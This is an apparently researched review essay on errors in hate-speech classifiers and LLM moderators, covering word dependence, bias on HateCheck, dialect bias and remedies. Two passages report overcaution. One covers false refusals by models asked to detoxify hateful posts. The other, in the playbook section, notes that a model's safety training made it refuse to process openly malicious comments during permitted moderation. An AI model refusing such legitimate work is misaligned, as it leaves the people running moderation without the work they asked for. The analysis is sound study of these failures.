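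This doesn't establish that politics caused the flags. Rude remarks are common in political arguments, so a model that classified a comment as rude might reasonably place it in one. To test for causation, the researchers placed the same 5,000 harmless comments after different openings, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:". The table gives the percentage of comments that each model flagged.

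| Setting and speaker | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Something", "someone" | 0.60 | 0.98 | 5.56 |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86 | 1.88 | 6.16 |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60 | 1.36 | 5.74 |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76 | 2.14 | 6.62 |

The largest effect was an increase of 1.16 percentage points, or 58 extra flags in 5,000 comments, for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Republican speaker. This more than doubled a very low rate. GPT-4 Turbo's rate never rose by more than 0.26 points, or 13 comments. A comment that is itself about politics might have a stronger effect than a short opening, but this experiment provides little evidence that topics explain most false positives.

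It also doesn't separate topics from words. The Democrat and the Republican are both discussing politics, so the difference between them must come from the party's name. This is a form of dependence on a word that is neither a slur nor an obscenity.

### Refusals to rewrite hateful posts

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models posts from three English datasets and asked them to "detoxify" each one while keeping its meaning. The models refused between 3% and 32% of the posts, depending on the model and dataset. These figures include answers that rewrote the post but added a moral lecture.

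Swear words appeared in about half of the refused posts from the Davidson dataset, 20% of those from HateXplain, and about 60% of those from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences.

These shares mean different things depending on how common swearing was among all the posts. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 posts, and 50 of those 100 contain swear words.

| Posts with swear words, out of 1,000 | Refused when the post swears | Refused when it does not |
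|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 750 (7%) |
| 700 | 50 of 700 (7%) | 50 of 300 (17%) |

In the first case, the model refuses posts with swear words about three times as often as other posts, and in the second, less than half as often. The second case may be closer to the truth for the Davidson dataset, since ElSherief and colleagues found expletives in 69.8% of its hateful posts. However, their figure is not directly comparable with the refusal test's, because the test also included the dataset's much more numerous offensive posts and used a language model to identify swear words.

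Im and colleagues divided each subject category's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts, so a ratio above 1 means that models refused posts in that category more often than average. The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. The same calculation for swear words would have directly tested their conclusion that swearing matters less than toxic meaning.

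Refused posts usually had higher toxicity scores than the average post in the same dataset. This is weaker evidence about toxic meaning than it looks, because the scores came from another classifier, which may itself give higher scores to posts with swear words.

Another result suggests that refusals do not depend on meaning alone. When the researchers translated HateXplain posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them and translated the results back, refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. The Chinese versions kept much of the original meaning but none of the English words. Weaker safety training in Chinese could also explain the drop, and translation may have softened some of the insults.

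Even a clear link between swearing and refusals would be little evidence of errors in moderation. A refusal means the model did not help with a request, and it may still have correctly classified the post as hateful.

### Hostility to women treated as a personal matter

The HateCheck study by Wang and Song gives clearer evidence of errors in how models classify hate speech, because the sentences it compares differ only in the name of the group.

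The formula for a model's excess misses on a group *g*, compared with the other six groups, is:

excess(*g*) = (1/325) Σₜ [*e*(*t*, *g*) − (1/6) Σₕ *e*(*t*, *h*)]

Here *t* is one of the 325 hateful templates, *h* is one of the other six groups, and *e* is 1 if the model missed the sentence and 0 if it caught it. A template adds 1 to the total for women if the model misses it only for women, and nothing if the model misses it for every group.

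Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave, using templates on which a model missed the sentence about women but caught the same sentence about other groups. The last column of the table counts the templates on which the model denied that the sentence about women targeted a protected group, or called it personal, but cited protected status for at least one other group.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women (percentage points) | Templates with contrasting reasons |
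|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 9 of 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 4 of 6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 22 of 30 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | 0 of 2 |

The least accurate model had the smallest gap, so a platform could not have found this problem by comparing overall accuracy.

"I have so much disdain for these women" is a typical case. Hy4 described it as "strong personal dislike toward a group of women" and passed it, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech for targeting a protected characteristic.

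English usage may explain part of the gap. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a characteristic the speaker could have left out. A threat to murder "that woman" is therefore weaker evidence of group hatred than the same threat with "that trans person", although HateCheck labels both hateful. But usage cannot explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening". Reporting results separately for sentences about individuals and sentences about whole groups would show how much of the gap remains.

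Röttger and colleagues had already found this gap in the original HateCheck test, but not in every model. A version of BERT trained on the Davidson tweets correctly classified only 35% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. Perspective scored about 80% for every group.

#### Adding a definition

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt left most of Hy4's gap in place. DeepSeek's excess for women fell from 4.4 to 2.6 points, and GLM's barely changed. Most of the remaining errors came with the same kind of reason as before.

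Wang and Song interpret this as showing that the definition failed, but the experiment is less conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points, which would have removed nearly all of its gap, to a rise of 0.5. The definition did not reliably close the gap, but it may have narrowed it.

For immigrants, the definition made Hy4 worse. Its excess misses rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. HateCheck counts immigrants under "national or ethnic origin", but someone reading the definition literally could disagree. A platform could fix this problem by adding "immigration status" to its policy.

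### Personal abuse and quoted hate

Wang and Song estimated that if four models made errors independently, all four would misclassify about three of HateCheck's 3,728 sentences. In fact, all four misclassified 26. Of these, 24 were attacks on individuals or on targets that HateCheck does not class as protected, such as "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed", which all four models labelled hateful.

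The models correctly recognised the hostility, so these errors are about what counts as hate speech. The original prompt did not define "hate speech", so the models could use a broader meaning. Wang and Song did not test whether a definition would help here, because they added one only for templates that name a group.

Attacks on individuals also cast doubt on models' explanations for missing hate against women. GLM did not classify "I really am just going to murder that woman" as hate speech, and its explanation was partly that the statement targeted an individual. But it did classify "She should be killed" as hate speech, although that also targets an individual. The stated reason may be a justification for the verdict rather than its cause.

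MiniMax made a different mistake with counter-speech, flagging 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. The rate was similar for every group. Some of the reasons it gave mention the quotation but still give the quoted words as grounds for flagging the sentence. The error is partly lexical, because the quoted phrase outweighed the condemnation around it, and partly conceptual, because MiniMax seems to treat repeating a hateful phrase as hateful in itself. It still classified 84% of these sentences correctly, compared with 16% for Perspective in 2020.

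The clearest lexical errors in the study involve reclaimed slurs, which account for most of GLM's false positives on sentences about black people. Disagreements among community members show that some of these labels are open to dispute.

The errors on women are harder to classify. They meet the definition of word dependence, because replacing "trans people" with "women" changes the model's verdict. To correct them, the model has to apply the same standard to hostility against both groups. Deleting slurs or obscenities from its vocabulary would not help, because neither term is offensive.

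A platform could not rely on the models' confidence to find these mistakes. MiniMax's reported confidence was at least 90% for 84% of its errors on HateCheck.

### From short templates to real posts

HateCheck probably overstates how well models handle real posts. Its sentences average about nine words and appear without the surrounding conversation. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Newer models may also have seen the sentences in training, since they have been public for years. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness.

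In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested two recent OpenAI models on HateCheck and three other datasets. They gave the models a definition for each dataset and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

| Dataset | Texts | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Short test sentences | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| DynaHate | Texts written to fool classifiers | 0.897 | 0.858 |
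| HateXplain | Posts from Twitter and Gab | 0.776 | 0.677 |
| MHS | Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | 0.682 | 0.691 |

Both models did better on texts that people had written to fool classifiers than on ordinary posts and comments, so difficult wording cannot explain all the errors. The lower scores reflect uncertain labels as well as mistakes by the models. Annotators have to guess what the writer of a real comment meant, whereas people who write test sentences know what they mean, and some of HateXplain's labels are doubtful.

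Definitions had unpredictable effects here too. Across the systems that Paschalides and colleagues tested, adding a definition changed up to 28% of a model's answers. Adding one significantly improved agreement with the human labels in 29% of comparisons and reduced it in another 29%.

#### Bullying on YouTube

For *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025), two reviewers labelled 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of bullying. Three language models then judged whether each comment was harmful.

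| Model | Harmful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 28% | 2% |

Many false positives involved emotional language. Gemini often flagged expressions of concern such as "please take care of yourself", and GPT-4.1 flagged mentions of breakdowns and recovery. Claude's false positives more often involved sarcasm, exaggeration or casual swearing. The models also missed mockery that depends on outside knowledge. For example, Claude did not flag "Send this man back to Arkham", a reference to the asylum in the Batman stories.

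Muminovic does not report how many errors had each cause, so the examples cannot show whether swearing or emotional language caused more of them. The study also concerns bullying, which includes attacks on individuals that a hate speech rule would not cover.

#### A random day on Twitter

Most datasets overstate the share of hate speech. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *HateDay* by labelling 240,000 tweets chosen at random from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The researchers tested Perspective, several open classifiers and two small language models using average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The systems' mean score was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

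This drop overstates the decline in performance. Ranking texts at random would give an average precision close to the share of hateful texts, which is about 69% for the English HateCheck but under 1% for the random tweets. An average precision of 9.4% is poor for a moderator who has to read the flagged tweets, but it is many times better than chance.

The systems often missed hatred of political groups. *HateDay* counts "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but HateCheck's definition does not cover attacks on people for their political views. Some of these misses may therefore come from a narrower definition than *HateDay*'s.

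In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a larger study of the same day, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of them, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. Because hateful tweets are so rare, this would happen even with HateCheck-level accuracy. Suppose a model catches 96% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. In 100,000 tweets, it would catch 278 of the 290 hateful ones and wrongly flag about 3,990 others, so only about one flag in fifteen would be correct.

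Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest, 38% were offensive but not hateful. This figure does not isolate the effect of swearing, because the "offensive" category in *HateDay* combines profanity with aggression towards people outside protected groups. One example without obscenity is "Stop spewing rubbish, fool". A classifier could score such a tweet highly because it mistakes personal abuse for hate, or score a cheerful tweet highly because it contains swearing. Separate error rates for insults without swearing and for swearing without insults would show which mistake is more common in real posts.

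## How word dependence is learned and what reduces it

A model trained on labelled posts learns whatever patterns best predict the labels. If most training posts containing a certain word are labelled hateful, the model learns to treat that word as strong evidence of hate, even when other words in those posts express the hostility. The strength of this association depends on how researchers collected the posts and how annotators labelled them. A written policy can have a similar effect on a model given the policy as input.

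### A model with one word

An invented classifier checks only whether a post contains one listed word. In its training data, 70% of posts with the word are hateful, compared with 2% of the rest. Logistic regression, the method Davidson and colleagues used for their classifier, models the log-odds of hate:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *wx*

Here *p* is the probability that the post is hateful, *x* is 1 if the post contains the word and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the word's weight. For posts without the word, *b* = log(0.02 / 0.98) ≈ −3.9. For posts with it, the log-odds are log(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.8. The difference is *w*, about 4.7.

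Now suppose a gaming forum adopts the classifier. Its users mostly use the word to joke with friends, so only 10% of the posts containing it are hateful. The classifier scores all of these posts 0.70, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flags them all, and nine flags in ten are wrong. It scores all other posts 0.02, so it misses every hateful post that lacks the word. If 2% of those other posts are hateful, as in the training data, the right weight for the word on this forum would be about 1.7.

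Real classifiers use many words, so the rest of a post can change the score. But in this example, the classifier would flag a hateful post without the word only if other words added 3.9 to its log-odds. An insinuation made of everyday words is unlikely to contain any with such large weights.

### Datasets collected by keyword

Because hateful posts are rare, researchers usually search for likely examples instead of sampling at random. Davidson and colleagues searched for terms from Hatebase, so their classifier had little chance to learn what hate looks like without a slur. The tweets it rated most likely to be hateful tended to contain several racial or homophobic slurs. Another tweet said that people who aren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants "have no right to be alive in the US", and the classifier labelled it harmless. Davidson and colleagues concluded that researchers need hateful training examples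 that do not depend on particular keywords.

A search can also turn inoffensive words into misleading cues. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined six datasets, including a widely used set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Many of these tweets are about female football commentators, a subject that attracts sexist remarks, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse.

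The researchers trained a classifier on this dataset and tested it on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% were, so at least 325 of its 350 flags were wrong. This is close to what happens on the invented gaming forum.

Identity terms can become cues in the same way. In another of the six datasets, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues had already shown, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, that imbalanced training data can bias a classifier.

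Testing a classifier on a different dataset can expose these shortcuts. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets had an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 on tweets from the same dataset, but between 53 and 62 on the other five. Classifiers trained on the two largest datasets, which were closer to random samples, each scored about 85 on the other dataset. Sampling may not explain the whole difference. About three-quarters of the abusive posts in those two datasets contained an openly abusive word, compared with 44% in Waseem and Hovy's, and explicit abuse may be easier to recognise in a new dataset.

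More recent work shows the same weakness. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on HateXplain. The model reached an AUC of 0.87 on other HateXplain posts but only 0.60 on HateCheck.

### Labels that merge offence with hate

Many datasets combine hateful and merely offensive posts under one label. If a researcher merges the hateful and offensive tweets in the dataset collected by Davidson and colleagues, 83% of the dataset counts as violations, but only 7% of those violations are hateful. A classifier trained on these labels would mainly learn to detect offensive language.

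Röttger and colleagues merged the labels the other way when they trained their two versions of BERT, so offensive words appeared mostly in the non-hateful class. This may explain why both versions handled HateCheck's harmless swearing well but missed some of its hateful sentences with profanity.

Keeping the labels separate doesn't help if annotators react to single words. Coders labelled as hateful a tweet that asked why nobody boycotted the name "redskins" for being racist. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the coders skimmed the tweet and noticed that word. Coders also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as only offensive. This could explain why the BERT model trained on their labels missed so many of HateCheck's attacks on women.

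### Annotators and dialect

A word that offends an annotator may be ordinary in the writer's dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* for African American English, a dialect many black Americans speak. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score of 95%.

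The researchers trained one classifier on the tweets from Davidson and colleagues and another on about 100,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model based on word frequencies. The table shows how often the classifiers wrongly gave tweets each label.

| Training data and label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
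| Davidson, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson, "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The large gaps concern offensive and abusive language. With the Davidson data, false hate speech labels were more common for white-aligned English. A platform that removes only hate speech would avoid most of this bias only if it kept the hate speech label separate from the offensive and abusive ones.

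Because the dialect model relies on words, some of the gap may reflect obscenities and reclaimed slurs that it associates with the dialect. But a gap also appears without the dialect model. The classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled tweets as offensive about 1.5 times as often when their authors identified themselves as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports a similar bias against African American English in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

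Annotators were less likely to judge tweets in African American English potentially offensive when they had more context. Sap, Card and colleagues asked workers whether such tweets could offend anyone. Without extra information, 42.5% of answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect and 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the writer's likely race.

The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows a way to change annotations, but the researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so they did not measure how much this would reduce a model's errors.

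### Policies that name words

Under some written rules, using a particular word is enough for a violation. Girón and colleagues compare hate speech definitions from ten organisations and platforms, including UNESCO's, which covers communication "that attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" against people for who they are. Read literally, this definition counts pejorative language as hate speech even without an attack. ShieldGemma's policy is more direct and names racial slurs.

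Retraining on better data would not correct this problem, because a model that follows such a policy should flag the word. The policy needs exceptions for quotation, reclaimed use and counter-speech. Even then, the model may apply them badly, as ShieldGemma did when an exception for reclaimed language also lowered its scores for derogatory posts.

### Rebalancing, pairing and penalising words

The most direct remedy for a skewed dataset is to add harmless posts containing the overused word. Suppose the invented training set has 1,000 posts with the word, 700 of them hateful. Adding 6,000 harmless ones lowers the hateful share from 70% to 10% and the word's weight from 4.7 to 1.7.

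The one-word classifier would then score all these posts at 0.10, so rebalancing would only replace its false positives with 700 missed hateful posts. To tell the hateful posts from the rest, a classifier also needs to learn from the words around the listed one. Wiegand and colleagues recommend adding posts when a dataset has only a few misleading words, but say that Waseem and Hovy's dataset has too many for this to solve the problem completely.

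Training on **paired examples** makes a classifier rely more on the words around a given term. A researcher can write two posts that differ in one word and deserve the same label, such as "My gay neighbour plays the piano" and "My straight neighbour plays the piano", so that "gay" doesn't help predict the label within the pair. A researcher can also reverse the label with a small edit, as in "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". "Immigrants" then appears equally often in the hateful and harmless versions, but "hate" may become a new shortcut unless the training data also includes posts that quote it to condemn it.

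DynaHate contains label-reversing edits of this kind. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, the best model trained on DynaHate scored 90.4 out of 100 on macro-F1 on other DynaHate texts, so models can learn to classify such texts well. But the researchers did not test models trained on DynaHate on any other dataset or compare training with and without the edits, so the score does not show how much the edits helped.

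**Penalties** work on the model instead of the data. Training normally minimises the prediction error. A developer can add a cost for relying on listed words:

total loss = prediction error + *λ* Σⱼ *c*ⱼ²

Here *c*ⱼ is the contribution of listed word *j* to the score, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. As *λ* grows, the listed words contribute less and the model has to use other evidence. Deleting the words from the text is the extreme case, since it reduces their contribution to zero.

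Wiegand and colleagues tested word deletion on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Removing 25 topic words such as "football" lowered the classifier's F1 score from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the 17 search terms lowered it to 76.3. The drops suggest that part of the original score came from shortcuts. The researchers did not report how the classifier performed on other datasets after the deletions, so we can't tell whether deletion helped there.

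A penalty is better suited to topic words and identity terms than to slurs. In "You are just a [slur] to me", the slur is the only evidence of group hatred, so a model that could not use it would miss the attack.

### Contrastive training and specialised embeddings

Contrastive training aims to teach a model to recognise insinuation, which reducing the influence of slurs does not do. It changes the vectors that represent texts, called embeddings, so that related texts are closer together and unrelated ones further apart. For implicit hate, researchers can train a model to place a veiled post near a plain statement of what it implies.

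*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings* compares earlier contrastive methods with the simpler approach of fine-tuning general embedding models already trained on large and varied collections of text. The table gives macro-F1 scores for models trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus and tested on four datasets. LAHN and CCL are contrastive methods, and NV-Embed is a general embedding model with 7 billion parameters.

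| Model | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN, using RoBERTa | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| CCL, using HateBERT | 77.6 | 66.4 | 63.1 | not reported |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

NV-Embed is barely better than LAHN on the dataset used for training, but much better on the other three. Size probably helped, because RoBERTa and HateBERT are far smaller. But size cannot be the only reason, since Qwen3 8B is slightly larger than NV-Embed and did much worse. NV-Embed's earlier training also used contrastive methods, so its success isn't evidence against contrastive training in general.

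On the Implicit Hate Corpus, NV-Embed missed 20% of the hateful posts and flagged 14% of the harmless ones. BERTweet, a BERT-style model for tweets, missed 18% and flagged 21%, so NV-Embed separated the two classes somewhat better overall.

In another attempted remedy, researchers gave BERTweet a description of each tweet's background, written by a language model, and an estimate of the emotions it expressed. False positives fell from 21% to 10%, but misses rose from 18% to 38%. Accuracy still improved, from 79.5% to 81.7%, because most of the posts were harmless.

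Fine-tuning did not remove NV-Embed's sensitivity to group names either. The fine-tuned model gave "Jews are stupid" a 0.69 probability of being hateful, "Black people are stupid" 0.65 and "White people are stupid" 0.53. "They are stupid" scored 0.41, which is reasonable because the sentence names no protected group. The differences between the named groups are harder to justify, and a threshold of 0.6 would flag the sentences about Jews and Black people but not the one about White people.

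### Retrieved examples

Developers can also include labelled examples in a language model's prompt without retraining it. For each new post, a program retrieves similar posts from a labelled collection. If the examples use the same words but have different labels, they may show the model that those words alone do not determine the label.

Kim and Lee tested several ways to choose examples for Qwen 2.5 7B on the Implicit Hate Corpus. One method picked posts with similar wording, and another favored posts about the same group. Their adaptive method started with the group-based examples. It switched to similarly worded posts if the group-based examples matched the post poorly and the model had based its answer on a phrase of one to three words. The error rates in the table are calculated from their published recall figures.

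| Examples in the prompt | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 34% |
| Eight at random | 24% | 32% |
| Eight with similar wording | 25% | 26% |
| Eight with priority to the same group | 27% | 25% |
| Eight chosen adaptively | 22% | 23% |

Choosing examples by wording or group greatly reduced false positives but made the model miss a few more hateful posts. Only the adaptive method reduced both kinds of error, so it improved the model's ability to separate hateful from harmless posts.

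The improvement may not carry over to other platforms. Kim and Lee tested only one model and one dataset. The examples and the test posts came from the same corpus, so the examples could also teach the model the labelling habits of that corpus's annotators, including their disputed decisions. A platform using the method would need its own large labelled collection, and the model would have to classify some posts twice.

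### Definitions and reasoning over a policy

In experiments by Melis and colleagues, giving models a definition of hate speech improved some and made another worse. A precise definition should help when a model recognises hostility but misjudges what counts as hate speech. On HateCheck, the best definition raised the macro-F1 of Flan-T5, an older Google model, from 72.2 to 76.3, and that of Mistral 7B from 78.6 to 81.7. Llama 3's score fell from 84.8 without a definition to 76.7 with HateCheck's own.

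Some additions worked better than others with Mistral. A sentence explaining that hate speech can be implicit reduced errors on misleading harmless sentences from 35% to 28%, and on hateful sentences with altered spellings from 21% to 20%. An exception for attacks on someone's personality, traits or opinions reduced errors on the harmless sentences further, to 23%, but raised errors on the hateful ones to 29%. The paper gives the same figure, 29.23%, for another group of hateful sentences, so one of the two may be a misprint.

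Melis and colleagues recommend choosing a definition according to the error a platform most wants to avoid. That is sensible, but it treats a definition partly as a way to adjust strictness, and a definition's effects are still not predictable, even with newer models. For example, HateCheck's definition left gaps in how DeepSeek and Hy4 treated women and immigrants.

Some guard models reason over a written policy before classifying a post. In principle, they could identify a clause that prohibits slurs, check whether an exception for quotation applies, and generate an explanation of the decision for a moderator. This would address both unclear policies and superficial reading of posts. A platform could also change its rules without retraining the model.

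Clearer policies have improved some models and worsened others, and step-by-step reasoning about profanity has made some models more lenient and others stricter. A good test of a guard model that combines the two would keep the posts fixed, add one exception to the policy, and check whether verdicts changed only for the posts the exception covers. Researchers would also need to compare the results with those from simply changing the threshold. The comparison should include time and computing power, since longer reasoning takes more of both.

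### Checklists

A checklist replaces one question about hate speech with several narrower ones. Girón and colleagues used ten questions, including whether the text targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises the group, or calls for violence. Another was whether the writer endorses the hostile message or is quoting, criticising or satirising it.

A language model answered each question in a separate call, without access to its other answers. A decision tree trained on labelled posts then combined the ten answers. Such a tree could learn to classify a post as harmless when it contains a slur but the writer does not endorse the attack, so the checklist addresses the tendency to treat a slur as proof of hate.

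Using the checklist instead of asking directly whether the text was hateful raised the AUC of Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, from 0.88 to 0.96 on HateCheck and from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain. A change in strictness alone could not have produced these gains. The checklist helped most of the eight models on all five datasets, but had mixed effects on the smallest, Llama 3 1B.

The comparison gave the checklist two advantages. Its prompts contained examples, while the direct question had none, and its decision tree was trained on labelled posts. Giving the direct question the same advantages would show how much of the gain came from splitting up the decision.

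Girón and colleagues also compared the checklist with fine-tuning. The table shows the AUC for Mistral Small after training on each of three datasets. "Other" is the average over the four remaining datasets. MHS is the collection of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

| Training data | Checklist, same dataset | Checklist, other | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Fine-tuned, other |
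|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHS | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| HateXplain | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Stormfront | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

After fine-tuning on HateXplain, Mistral's AUC on HateCheck was only 0.52, hardly better than chance, while with the checklist it was 0.95. But fine-tuning gave better average results on other datasets in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and training data. These included all eight combinations with MHS, so good training data can matter more than the method.

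The paper's claim that checklists are more robust rests largely on relative AUC, which divides a model's score on a new dataset by its score on the original one. A low original score raises this ratio. With MHS as training data, Llama 3 1B had a relative AUC of 108% with the checklist and 99% with fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuned model performed much better on every dataset.

Answering ten separate questions also takes time. The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, needed 2.7 seconds per text on one graphics card, or about seven and a half hours for 10,000 comments. The checklist doesn't supply missing facts either. If a reclaimed slur is acceptable only from a member of the group, asking whether the writer endorses hostility does not show whether the writer is a member.

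Models can also struggle to connect an attack with its target. In *SPAR-Hate*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify each target, the words attacking it and whether the attack was harmful. Even with a procedure that compared answers from several perspectives, GPT-5.4 scored 15.8 out of 100 for getting all three exactly right in English. The measure is strict, because selecting one extra word counts as an error, and a yes-or-no question about the target is easier. Still, the result is a reason to check each answer in a checklist as well as the final verdict.

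### Adaptive playbooks

A playbook is a set of written instructions that a system revises after making mistakes. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used one to classify comments whose meaning depends on missing context. A language model classified a training comment and cited the rules it had used. In further calls, the model compared its reasoning with the correct label, proposed changes to the rules, and removed changes that seemed too specific. It then classified the comment again with the revised playbook.

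The playbook was part of a larger system that first sorted comments into three types. A small BERT model classified comments with an obvious meaning. For comments with hidden targets, a language model wrote an explanation to help another small classifier. The playbook handled only the context-dependent comments. On those in SBIC, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the other two methods. On a Chinese dataset called ProsCons, it was only 0.2 percentage points better than the second method.

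Based on estimates from the published accuracy and F1 scores, the whole system made fewer errors of both kinds on SBIC than GPT-4 with five examples. In every 100 comments, it correctly identified about 42 hateful and 41 harmless ones, while GPT-4 identified about 39 and 36.

Results on State_ToxiCN, another Chinese dataset, look more like a trade-off. The playbook system's accuracy was 74.7%, close to the 74.0% of DuPL, in which language models debate the possible hateful elements of a comment. But by the same calculation, the playbook system caught about 34 of every 100 hateful comments, compared with 55 for DuPL. Its accuracy was similar because it correctly passed many more harmless comments. These estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over three runs.

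The small BERT model also continued to make lexical errors, such as flagging a Chinese comment that used profanity to praise a gamer's skill. Using the playbook for such obvious comments raised accuracy on three of the four datasets, for example from 82% to 89% on SBIC. But it took seconds or tens of seconds per comment instead of a few hundredths of a second, and the language model's safety training sometimes made it refuse to process openly malicious comments. When it handled the three types separately, the system averaged 1.8 seconds per SBIC comment, compared with 6.4 for DuPL.

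Wang, Tao and colleagues did not test whether a playbook developed on one dataset works on another. The part of the system for hidden targets also trained on the test comments, using its own predicted labels rather than the correct ones. A platform judging new comments as they arrive could not train on them first. A fairer test would fix the playbook and both classifiers, then apply them to comments from a different platform.
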